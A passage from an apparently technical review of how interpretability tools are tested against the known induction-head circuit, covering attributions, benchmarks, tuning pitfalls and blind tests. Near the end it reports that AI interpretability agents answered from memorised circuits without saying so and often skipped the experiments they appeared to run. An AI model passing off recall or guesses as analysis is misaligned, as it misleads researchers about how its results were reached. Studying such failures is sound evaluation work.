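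Causal scrubbing had already revealed longer matching in a two-layer model, where both induction heads used it. In GPT-2 small, however, some induction heads seem to use longer matches and others shorter ones.

Kissane and colleagues also used their features to clarify what the induction heads contribute to indirect object identification. Later heads need information about where the repeated name first appeared, and Wang and colleagues hadn't worked out how the model represents it. Three features suggested that the model records whether the name came before or after "and" in "John and Mary". To test this, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered sentences. The model kept 93% of the logit difference when the altered sentences had different names and filler text added in two places, but had the repeated name on the same side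 of "and". It kept 43% when the only change was from "and" to "alongside".

### Why frozen attention leaves out the reason

An attribution graph shows how features influence later features and the output on a single prompt. The usual method freezes the attention weights to keep these influences linear. If a head gave 90% of its attention to one token, the graph treats 0.9 as a constant. The graph can show what information the head moved from that token, but not why the head attended there.

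In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The original attribution graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", which is the copying half of induction. It lacked the matching half, in which the second "Aunt" leads the head to the token after the first "Aunt".

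Autoencoders trained on attention outputs have the same limitation, as Kissane and colleagues and Jermyn and colleagues both acknowledge. A tool of either kind can therefore pass a test on what an induction head copies without being able to explain why the head attends where it does.

Kamath and colleagues filled the gap with query-key attributions, which break down a head's attention score before the softmax. The score combines the vectors at the query and key positions through the query-key product, W_QK. A sparse autoencoder writes each of the two vectors as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features. If feature i has direction u_i and activity a_i at the query position, and feature j has direction u_j and activity c_j at the key position, then

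contribution of the pair = a_i c_j (u_iᵀ W_QK u_j)

The terms for pairs of features, together with those for the constants and errors, add up exactly to the attention score. Sorting them by size shows which pairs raised the score most. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so they could apply the method to the heads that mattered.

### What query-key attributions showed on induction

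For the heads that carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt", the largest terms suggested two overlapping rules: attend to any name, and more specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The researchers had to alter roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention, altering fewer than half as many heads was enough.

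The intervention is good evidence that these features matter, but the prompt is a poor test of matching because it contains only one name. A head that looked for any name would also find "Sally". Adding "Uncle Tom" to the prompt would help, since a head that matches "Aunt" should still choose "Sally".

In a second prompt, which is closer to the textbook account, the model completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue" after an earlier "Aunt Mary Sue". The feature for "Mary" in the query interacted with a feature for "token after 'Mary'" in the key, as the textbook account predicts. Separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles in the query interacted with the same kind of feature in the key. The head therefore seems to match tokens both literally and by meaning.

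The results for the earlier heads are harder to interpret. These heads carry "Aunt" forward to "Sally", where it becomes "last token was Aunt", as expected of previous-token heads. In the textbook account, previous-token heads attend by position, whatever the tokens are. But the largest terms in these heads' attention scores paired "first name" features with "title preceding name" features.

The model may really have heads that link names to titles, but the method may also have missed the effect of position. Some models add position information only when they calculate the attention scores, so it never appears in the vectors that the autoencoder breaks down. Kamath and colleagues set position aside, but one could test for its effect by giving the same heads random tokens. If the heads still attend to the previous token, position affects their attention and the list of feature pairs is incomplete.

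Query-key attributions explain a head's score for one position, not its final attention. The softmax computes attention from the scores for all positions, so a head may attend to "Sally" partly because other positions scored low. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those scores too, but they still had to look for important negative terms by hand. This is a minor problem for induction, because researchers already know which position should receive the most attention.

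### HeadVis and fuzzy induction

Anthropic researchers later built an interactive program around these attributions. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used it to study heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku on ordinary text, starting with induction to become familiar with the tool.

The program first plots every head by a chosen measure. For induction, the measure is Olsson and colleagues' prefix-matching score, calculated on ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens. The user then picks a head with an extreme score, looks at passages where it attends most strongly, and runs query-key attributions on a pair of tokens. A corresponding calculation for the output-value part shows what the head copies.

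Luger and colleagues found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers also matched tokens that were similar but not identical. One head attended from "'m" in "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm", which is ordinary induction. But in a poem, it attended most strongly from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hadn't appeared before.

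The attributions showed that a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacted with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head had matched the rhyme. The copying was literal, since the line break it attended to raised the prediction of another line break. Luger and colleagues conclude that only the query-key part is loose, and that once this head attends to a position, it copies as an ordinary induction head does.

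Researchers using HeadVis found attention heads that match words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Looser matching of this kind was already well known: *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier studies that describe semantic, concept and symbolic induction heads. HeadVis adds a way to see which features match in a particular case.

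The induction study is mainly a demonstration. The tool showed the expected attention pattern, and its output suggested a plausible explanation for the exception. But the detailed explanation of the rhyming head is based on attributions for one pair of tokens, in a passage chosen because the head responded strongly to it. Replacing "dream" with a word that doesn't rhyme would test this explanation. If the head still attended to the line break, the sound features would not be the main reason it does so.

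The induction score is also less useful for heads that do fuzzy matching, because it counts only exact repeats. A head that mostly matches rhymes or translations may score low, and random tokens contain few meaningful similarities for it to match. If a tool lists such a head, the head will count as a false positive under the usual answer key.

### HeadVis on less familiar heads

Induction was the easiest of the four cases that Luger and colleagues describe. They also looked at a head that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, it did three unrelated things:

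- it attended from one line break to an earlier one;
- it linked the two halves of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability";
- it linked the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776".

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, clearly separated the three behaviours. The attributions suggested that the head handled all years from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

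Another head, known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, turned out to do something closer to induction. Like an induction head, it copied from the position it attended to, but it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues think this may be one general behaviour, but they have not described it precisely enough to test.

The last head seemed to link places with people. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in a country, though one of them wasn't. In 98% of these sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. But the head was active in many passages of ordinary text that didn't clearly fit this rule.

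Kissane and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-2 small by a different method. The top ten features were all closely related in only 14 of its 144 heads, so about 90% of heads probably have more than one role. A tool that shows an induction head doing something other than induction on ordinary text may therefore be right.

### Susceptibilities

In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a small outside influence, such as a magnetic field. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models by asking how much a head would respond if the training data contained slightly more of a particular kind of text.

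Retraining the model for every kind of text would be expensive. Instead, they made many small random changes to the trained weights, favouring changes that did little harm, and used the relation

susceptibility = −Cov(L_C, ℓ_xy − L)

Here, L is the model's overall loss, L_C is the rise in that loss from changing only the weights of head C, and ℓ_xy is the loss on token y after text x. Baker and colleagues then subtracted each head's average. After this step, a negative value means that when changes to the head harm the model overall, they also tend to make y less likely. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the head supports predicting y, and a positive value as a sign that the head suppresses that prediction.

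Baker and colleagues tested the method on a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters, in which earlier ablation work had identified an induction circuit. The circuit consisted of two induction heads, two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token. They calculated susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and ran a principal component analysis on each layer.

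The first component was nearly the same for all heads and seemed to reflect where words begin and end. The second was positive for every head in the known circuit and negative for all the others. In the text, it contrasted repeated token pairs with word endings. The same division appeared in four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starting points.

This checks the method against a known answer, and the match is unlikely to be due to chance. If the signs in a layer of eight heads were random but not all the same, they would match the known division about once in 127 tries. But because the first component is nearly uniform, the second has to give some heads positive values and others negative ones, so the method will always split the heads into two groups, even in a model with no induction. Running it on a checkpoint from before the induction heads form would show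 what such a split looks like when it has no known meaning.

The second component accounts for only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, so a researcher without a known circuit to look for might reasonably have ignored it.

Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between susceptibilities and the damage done by ablation. They took this as a sign that the method provides new information, but a method that measured something irrelevant would also show almost no correlation. Their interpretation is plausible because the method's results match the known circuit. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), a follow-up, says that the earlier work established the method only for very small language models.

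### Changing the training data

A stronger test is to use a tool's output to predict what will happen in an experiment. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did this by reversing the calculation. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data should change the model's internal measurements by

dμ = χ dh

To get a desired change dμ, one solves for the smallest dh that produces it. For the induction circuit, this means reweighting tokens in the training loss according to their value on the second component.

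Strong induction tokens had large negative values. Wang and Murfet gave tokens below −2 a chosen weight and tokens above 0 the normal weight of 1, and interpolated in between. With a chosen weight of 4, for example, a token at −1 had a weight of 2.5. They trained four models with the original model's architecture for each of four chosen weights.

| Weight on strong induction tokens | Effect on induction heads |
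|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed |
| 1 (normal training) | Usually one, sometimes two |
| 2 | Formed earlier than in normal training |
| 4 | Formed earlier, with higher scores and often three heads |

Training lasted about 20,000 steps, well past the point where induction heads normally appear. Wang and Murfet measured these heads by their prefix-matching scores, which don't depend on susceptibilities. Previous-token heads showed a similar pattern. The experiment therefore confirms that the second component picks out text that matters for forming the circuit.

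Wang and Murfet's experiment doesn't show that susceptibilities were needed to find that text. A simple search for repeated pairs might have picked out many of the same tokens. For Hapax, Şahin and colleagues used such a rule to leave repeated pairs out of the loss, which weakened induction heads without eliminating them. The two studies' models and training data were too different for a fair comparison. Wang and Murfet could have trained further models with weights based on a simple search, and others with the same weights assigned to random tokens. Without these models, we can't tell how much the susceptibilities added.

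When Wang and Murfet gave the strongest induction tokens no weight, the heads' susceptibilities to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat.

A second experiment, on brackets, shows why success on induction may not carry over. A model could learn to check either that brackets nest correctly or only that there are equal numbers of opening and closing ones. Wang and Murfet added training examples intended to make the counting rule more complex, by their measure, and so harder to learn. More models did learn nesting, but not for the predicted reason. The measured complexity of counting fell instead of rising, and that of nesting fell further. The prediction may have failed because the calculation behind it assumes very small changes in the data.

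### When the tool and the textbook account disagree

Several of these tools gave results that the textbook account doesn't predict, and in each case either the tool or the account could be wrong. It helps to check first whether the tool could have shown what the account describes. An attribution graph with frozen attention can't show matching between queries and keys, and a single autoencoder feature can't represent general copying, so their absence from these results isn't evidence against the textbook account.

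If the tool could have given the textbook answer but gave a different one, the next step is to find an input for which the two answers predict different attention, and then measure the head's attention on it directly.

| Unexpected result | Experiment | Result that would support the tool |
|---|---|---|
| L5H1 needs a long match | Vary the number of matching tokens | Attention rises sharply from one match to two |
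| A head matches rhymes | Replace the rhyming word | Attention to the line break disappears |
| An early head looks for titles, not the previous token | Use random tokens | The head stops attending to the previous token |

Kissane and colleagues ran the first of these experiments, and its result supported their tool. Anyone with access to the model's attention weights could run the other two just as easily.

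Sometimes the disagreement is about how much of a model's attention is induction. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild heads' attention patterns from pairs of query and key features. In almost every version of the method, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of its performance, and adding more features didn't improve it. Many of the induction features were easy to interpret, including some that matched surnames or compass directions. But the method couldn't reproduce the attention patterns accurately with a reasonable number of active features.

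When Jermyn and colleagues compared the rebuilt attention patterns with the originals, they found that a thousand induction features had not reproduced the heads' attention. That many should have been enough if the heads did little besides induction. The researchers suspect that the tool's design is at fault, because features that each match along a single direction may be too simple to describe attention. Checking only whether the tool could find induction features would not have revealed the problem.

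## How much trust a passed test earns

A tool that finds the known induction heads is more likely to be sound than one that misses them. How much more likely depends on how often an unsound tool would pass the same test.

### The test as evidence

The numbers in this example are invented, purely to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose there is an even chance, before any testing, that a new tool is sound, meaning that it reports what is really in the model. A sound tool passes the induction test 95% of the time. An unsound one passes 30% of the time, perhaps because it favours heads with large outputs and the induction heads happen to be among them. Then

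chance that the tool is sound after a pass = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 76%

chance that the tool is sound after a failure = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 7%

We learn more from a failure than from a pass because induction is an easy test, which sound tools rarely fail but many unsound tools can pass. If 95% of sound tools and 30% of unsound tools pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a tool is sound by 0.95/0.30, or about 3, while a failure divides them by 0.70/0.05, or 14.

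Negative controls make a pass stronger evidence that a tool is sound. If they catch two-thirds of the unsound tools that would otherwise have passed, the false pass rate drops from 30% to 10%, and a tool that passes has a 90% chance of being sound. Adding a second independent test with the original rates instead works about as well, since a tool that passes both tests has a 91% chance of being sound.

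The tests are independent only if an unsound tool that passed the first is no more likely than other unsound tools to pass the second, which is a strong condition. If 80% of the unsound tools that passed the first test also pass the second, because both tests miss the same flaw, then two passes give only a 79% chance that the tool is sound, barely more than one pass gives. For example, the faulty matrix library of Elhage and colleagues would probably also have passed on a second and a third two-layer model.

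How strongly a failed test counts against a tool depends on how well the reference circuit is known. In a large model where the reference circuit is uncertain, a sound tool might pass only 60% of the time. A failure would then leave a 36% chance that the tool is sound, which is too high to justify discarding it.

### Sound on induction, sound on something else

So far "sound" has meant sound on induction. Researchers care about some other target behaviour, and a tool that is sound on induction can still fail there. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool has a 60% chance of being sound on the target behaviour if it is sound on induction, and a 10% chance if it is not.

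| Evidence | Sound on induction | Sound on the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 50% | 35% |
| One pass | 76% | 48% |
| Two independent passes | 91% | 55% |
| Certainty about induction | 100% | 60% |

The last column can't go above 60%, no matter how many induction tests the tool passes. After one or two of them, it is better to work on a test more like the target.

Induction differs from the behaviours people want to explain in several ways that could keep that ceiling low, and one is circuit size. The textbook induction circuit in a two-layer model has about 20 connections. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports a circuit with 312 components and 4,521 connections in GPT-2 large for WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation of a passage, it reports 734 components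 and 18,456 connections in Llama-7B, and this larger circuit preserved less of the model's behaviour. A different extraction method from the paper's own might find smaller circuits. But a tool that ranks three heads correctly could easily do worse at ranking several hundred components with small effects.

Induction also relies mostly on attention heads, so a tool could handle MLPs badly and still get a perfect score. In the greater-than task, by contrast, late MLPs perform the comparison.

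Anyone can also see which token an induction head should copy. Many other explanations instead involve an abstract quantity inside the model, such as whether a sum requires carrying a one, and this quantity may not correspond to any single head or token.

Finally, the tester knows the answer for induction, which makes it possible to notice a bad result but also affects which results get rechecked. A researcher checks the code if the tool returns a strange head on induction, but may publish the same head when studying an unexplained behaviour. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, so this worry applies well beyond induction.

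### Evidence from benchmarks

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares tools across several tasks and models. Its tasks are indirect object identification (IOI), two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions. One part of the benchmark adds questions about cities. Induction isn't among the tasks, although the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small contains induction heads.

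To score a method, Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. For each circuit C they calculate

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the difference between the logits of the right answer and the answer to an altered prompt, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The score is the area between the curve of f and the line f = 1, so 0 is best.

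| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
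| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.76 |

Five of these methods are practically tied in GPT-2 small, but their scores on the same task in Qwen range from 0.01 to 0.49. Someone who tested them only on GPT-2 small, the usual model, would have had no reason to prefer one over another. In Llama, the last method, which keeps a connection if the two vectors at its ends are similar, does worse than random on IOI but far better than random on arithmetic.

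Comparing scores between columns is risky, because nobody knows the best achievable score for each task. All three gradient methods (EAP and the two forms of EAP-IG) do worse on ARC Challenge than in the other columns, but this may just mean that the model spreads the task over more components. The order of the methods within each column is better evidence. Averaging over activations gives the best score on IOI in Qwen, but on ARC Challenge it gives the worst score of the three gradient methods, and plain EAP gives the best.

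The full results also allow a rough check of whether failures carry over better than successes. Mueller and colleagues tested ten versions of the methods on IOI in both GPT-2 small and Qwen. Five scored 0.03 or better in GPT-2 small, and three of those did so again in Qwen. The other five scored 0.24 or worse in GPT-2 small, and none got below 0.15 in Qwen. Failures did carry over better here, as expected, though several of the ten versions are variants of one method. One exception is EAP with mean values instead of values from an altered prompt, which scored a poor 0.28 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.04 in Llama.

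GPT-2 small answers 92% of the IOI prompts correctly, but only 6% of the multiple-choice questions and 3% of ARC. Moving from the induction test to a harder behaviour therefore usually means changing both the model and the task. If the tool then fails, we can't tell which change caused the failure. Running the induction test in the larger model first would separate the two effects.

A follow-up competition on the benchmark's tasks, again without induction, gave similar results (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One entry, which traces whole paths through the model, scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen. Another, which keeps connections whose effects have a consistent sign across samples, was among the best overall. On the multiple-choice questions it scored 0.08 in Qwen and 0.07 in Gemma but 0.45 in Llama, where ordinary EAP-IG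 scored about 0.14. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the measure.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studies whether circuits are consistent and specific to their tasks, using addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a colour-copying question and the two levels of ARC. It also leaves out induction. These benchmarks show that success on one known behaviour does not reliably predict success on another, but they don't measure how well success on induction predicts anything.

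Tests on two well-studied circuits in the same model can lead to different conclusions about a method. In *S3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2027) removed the components that each method had selected in GPT-2 and measured how far accuracy fell. With activation patching, it fell by 71% on IOI and 55% on predicting the last letter of an acronym. With attribution patching, the fast gradient version, it fell by 13% and 0.2%. When the gradients were averaged, the order reversed, and accuracy fell by 0.2% on IOI and 2% on acronyms. The activation patching results are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 26 and 38 percentage points, so a single run could have given a very different result.

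These low figures are consistent with the good scores for gradient methods in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Zheng and colleagues selected components rather than connections, and they tested the model with the circuit removed, when spare heads can take over its function. In the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues tested what the circuit can do alone.

### When the expected answer may be wrong

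The second part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests tools that look for abstract quantities. A tester first guesses how the model solves a task, for example by adding the units and carrying a one. The tool has to identify which features hold the carry. To check, Mueller and colleagues run the model on "17 + 25" but replace the values of those features with their values from "30 + 47", where nothing carries. If the features hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

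In Gemma, the features the tools found passed this check about 31–33% of the time on average across layers, which is no better than chance. Results were slightly better in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a variable for carrying, so the low scores could come from poor tools or from a wrong guess about the model. Testers rarely face this ambiguity when they use repeated random tokens.

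In the same comparison, the features of sparse autoencoders generally located the chosen quantities no better than the plain dimensions of the model's vectors. For the position of the correct choice in Gemma's multiple-choice questions, for instance, the features averaged 48% and the plain dimensions 56%. These autoencoders decompose the residual stream, so the result doesn't undermine the induction features that Kissane and colleagues found in attention outputs. But it does show that finding clear features for copied tokens is weak evidence that sparse autoencoders will find good features for other things.

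### Tuning until the heads appear

Most tools have several settings, such as the threshold, the type of ablation, the measure of damage and the altered prompts. If the first run misses the induction heads, researchers will naturally change a setting and try again, but each retry makes an eventual pass less informative. In the earlier example, an unsound tool passes 30% of the time with one setting. If different settings gave independent results, its chance of passing at least once in k tries would be 1 − 0.7^k.

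| Settings tried | Chance that an unsound tool passes at least once | Chance that a tool that passes is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76% |
| 5 | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | 97% | 51% |

In this example, a pass after ten tries provides almost no evidence, and a reader who sees only the successful run can't tell. The loss is smaller in practice because real settings give related results.

Conmy and colleagues noticed that their methods seemed to need particular altered prompts and measures to score well on several tasks. ACDC did well on the docstring task with that task's own measure, but using IOI's own measure made it do worse on IOI. Settings that suit a known behaviour may not suit an unknown one, as with the choice of replacement values.

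With flexible tools, success also partly reflects what the tester asked for, because training can tune the tool to find it. In the 2025 competition, one entry passed the model's vectors through a small neural network while learning where a chosen quantity was. On questions about which country a city is in, this raised the average score in Llama from 58% to 70%. But Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method may find almost any quantity, including ones the model doesn't have.

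The usual remedy is to fix all settings before the deciding run, as Huang did in the ablation audit, and to report how many combinations were tried beforehand. Researchers can tune the settings on one model, test them on another trained from a different random seed, and then use the same settings on a second behaviour.

Mueller and colleagues let researchers develop a method on public examples, but the final score comes from private ones. For IOI, the private examples contain new names and objects, so researchers can't tune a method to those particular prompts, though they still know the task is IOI. Mueller and colleagues included multiple-choice questions and ARC partly because few people had studied them, since repeated work on the same tasks can produce improvements that apply only to those tasks.

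### Agents that already know the circuit

Researchers have started to give parts of interpretability work to AI agents, which choose experiments, run them and write the explanation. An agent's training data may include descriptions of a famous circuit such as induction heads, so a correct answer about that circuit doesn't show that the agent can analyse a model.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it components from six published circuits. It could look at attention patterns, patch activations and see which tokens a component's output favoured. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones. But when the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, it listed the types of head with their layer and head numbers, without running anything. It named L5H5, L5H8, L5H9 and L6H9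 as the induction heads. L5H5 and L6H9 are among the three heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in GPT-2 small, so an agent could do fairly well on the induction test from memory.

It would be hard to tell from the agent's reports that Claude remembered the circuit. Claude didn't mention that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the published terms and still made mistakes. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, also remembered the circuit.

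To see whether the agent was using its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with scrambled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

An agent that relied only on memory would do equally well at every noise level α. The tested agent's accuracy hardly changed at low α but fell substantially once α went above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain its performance. The agent could still have recalled a likely answer and then looked for results that fit, because the prompts stayed the same and it could recognise the task from them.

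Another weakness of checking for agreement with published work is that the published label may be wrong. Earlier researchers had called L2H6 in a Pythia model a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. If agents had been scored against the earlier label, one that had learned it would have done better than one that examined the head's behavior.

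Some tasks in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) are open to the same problem. Agents replicate ten well-known circuits, and their instructions include the hypothesis and possible methods. This may fairly test whether an agent can carry out a known analysis, but not whether it can discover one. The paper also includes open-ended questions that are not based on specific earlier research, so recall should help much less with them.

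### Planted behaviours and blind tests

One way to prevent recall is to test agents on newly built circuits. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers with planted circuits and left out IOI because agents might remember it. The circuits start as compiled programs, but further training gives the models more natural weights while discouraging components outside the circuit from contributing.

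The agents receive the circuit and have to explain it. On a subset of 31 tasks, Khan and colleagues compared their agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, using the same language model for both. Each described about 77% of the tasks correctly, but Claude Code ran a causal experiment in only 15 of the 31. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. An agent can't recall the answer when the circuit is planted, but it can still guess, so the tester has to read the record of what it did.

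Khan and colleagues then tried their agent on an addition circuit in Llama-3-8B. Other researchers had described this circuit after the stated training cutoffs of the models Khan's team used.

| Language model behind the agent | Planted tasks described correctly | Components explained correctly in Llama, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 1 |

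The agent with the best score on planted tasks did worst on the natural circuit. It often mistook a signal that only correlated with the right answer for a cause of it. Ten components from one circuit are too few for a reliable ranking, but the reversal is large. The planted circuits average only two components and, by design, have few of the backup heads that complicate real models.

Tests on planted circuits can also be too pessimistic. Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a known IOI circuit and scored how well each method separated the circuit's connections from the rest, where 0.5 is guessing. Patching each connection in turn scored 0.28, although it had the best score on the natural IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They used fewer examples for this method because it runs slowly, which may explain some of the low score. A tool that passes on both planted and natural circuits therefore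 deserves considerably more trust than one that passes on only one kind.

Blind tests guard against bias from the tester's expectations as well as from assumptions built into the tool, and they are easy to set up for induction. A colleague could prepare ten models with the same architecture, five trained normally and five in which induction heads never formed, for example because repeated text had no weight in the training loss. The colleague would check each model's prefix-matching scores and hide the labels, and the tester would then pick the five models with induction heads. Random guessing would have a 1 in 252 chance of success.

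One can also shuffle the heads within each layer to detect agents that have memorised head numbers. A layer adds up its heads' outputs, so moving each head's weights to a new slot leaves the model's predictions unchanged. An agent that reports L5H5 from memory will then probably be wrong. Shuffling can also reveal whether a search depends on the order of the heads, as ACDC's does.

### A sequence of tests

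Some software already labels its methods by how widely its developers have tested them. Seth and colleagues call six of their methods stable, after testing them on four model families. They call seven others research methods because they have checked those only on IOI in GPT-2. A fuller sequence of tests would also vary the behaviour and what the tester knows.

| Step | Test | What one may claim after a pass |
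|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small cases worked out on paper | The code does the intended calculation |
| 2 | Induction in a two-layer model, with negative controls and fixed settings | The method can find this mechanism in a simple model |
| 3 | Induction in the model that has the behaviour of interest | The method can find attention heads in a model of that size and type |
| 4 | Other published circuits with the same settings, including some with MLPs | The method works on those behaviours as well as induction |
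| 5 | Blind tests on planted behaviours | The method can find an answer the tester doesn't know, with a measured error rate for circuits of that kind |
| 6 | Predictions about the behaviour of interest, tested on new prompts | The particular claims that the experiments confirmed |

A failure at the first or second step is a good reason to stop and look for a bug. A failure at the third or fourth step may mean the reference is wrong, so the researcher should patch or ablate the disputed components before concluding that the tool is wrong.

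Suppose the tool has passed the first five steps and now reports that eleven heads produce an unexplained behaviour. The researcher can write down in advance how much removing those heads should weaken the behaviour, which similar behaviours should remain, and how much smaller the effect of removing matched control heads should be. If the results match these predictions, they are good evidence that the eleven heads matter on prompts of that kind. To say what the heads compute, the researcher needs a further prediction, such as which change to the input should redirect their attention.
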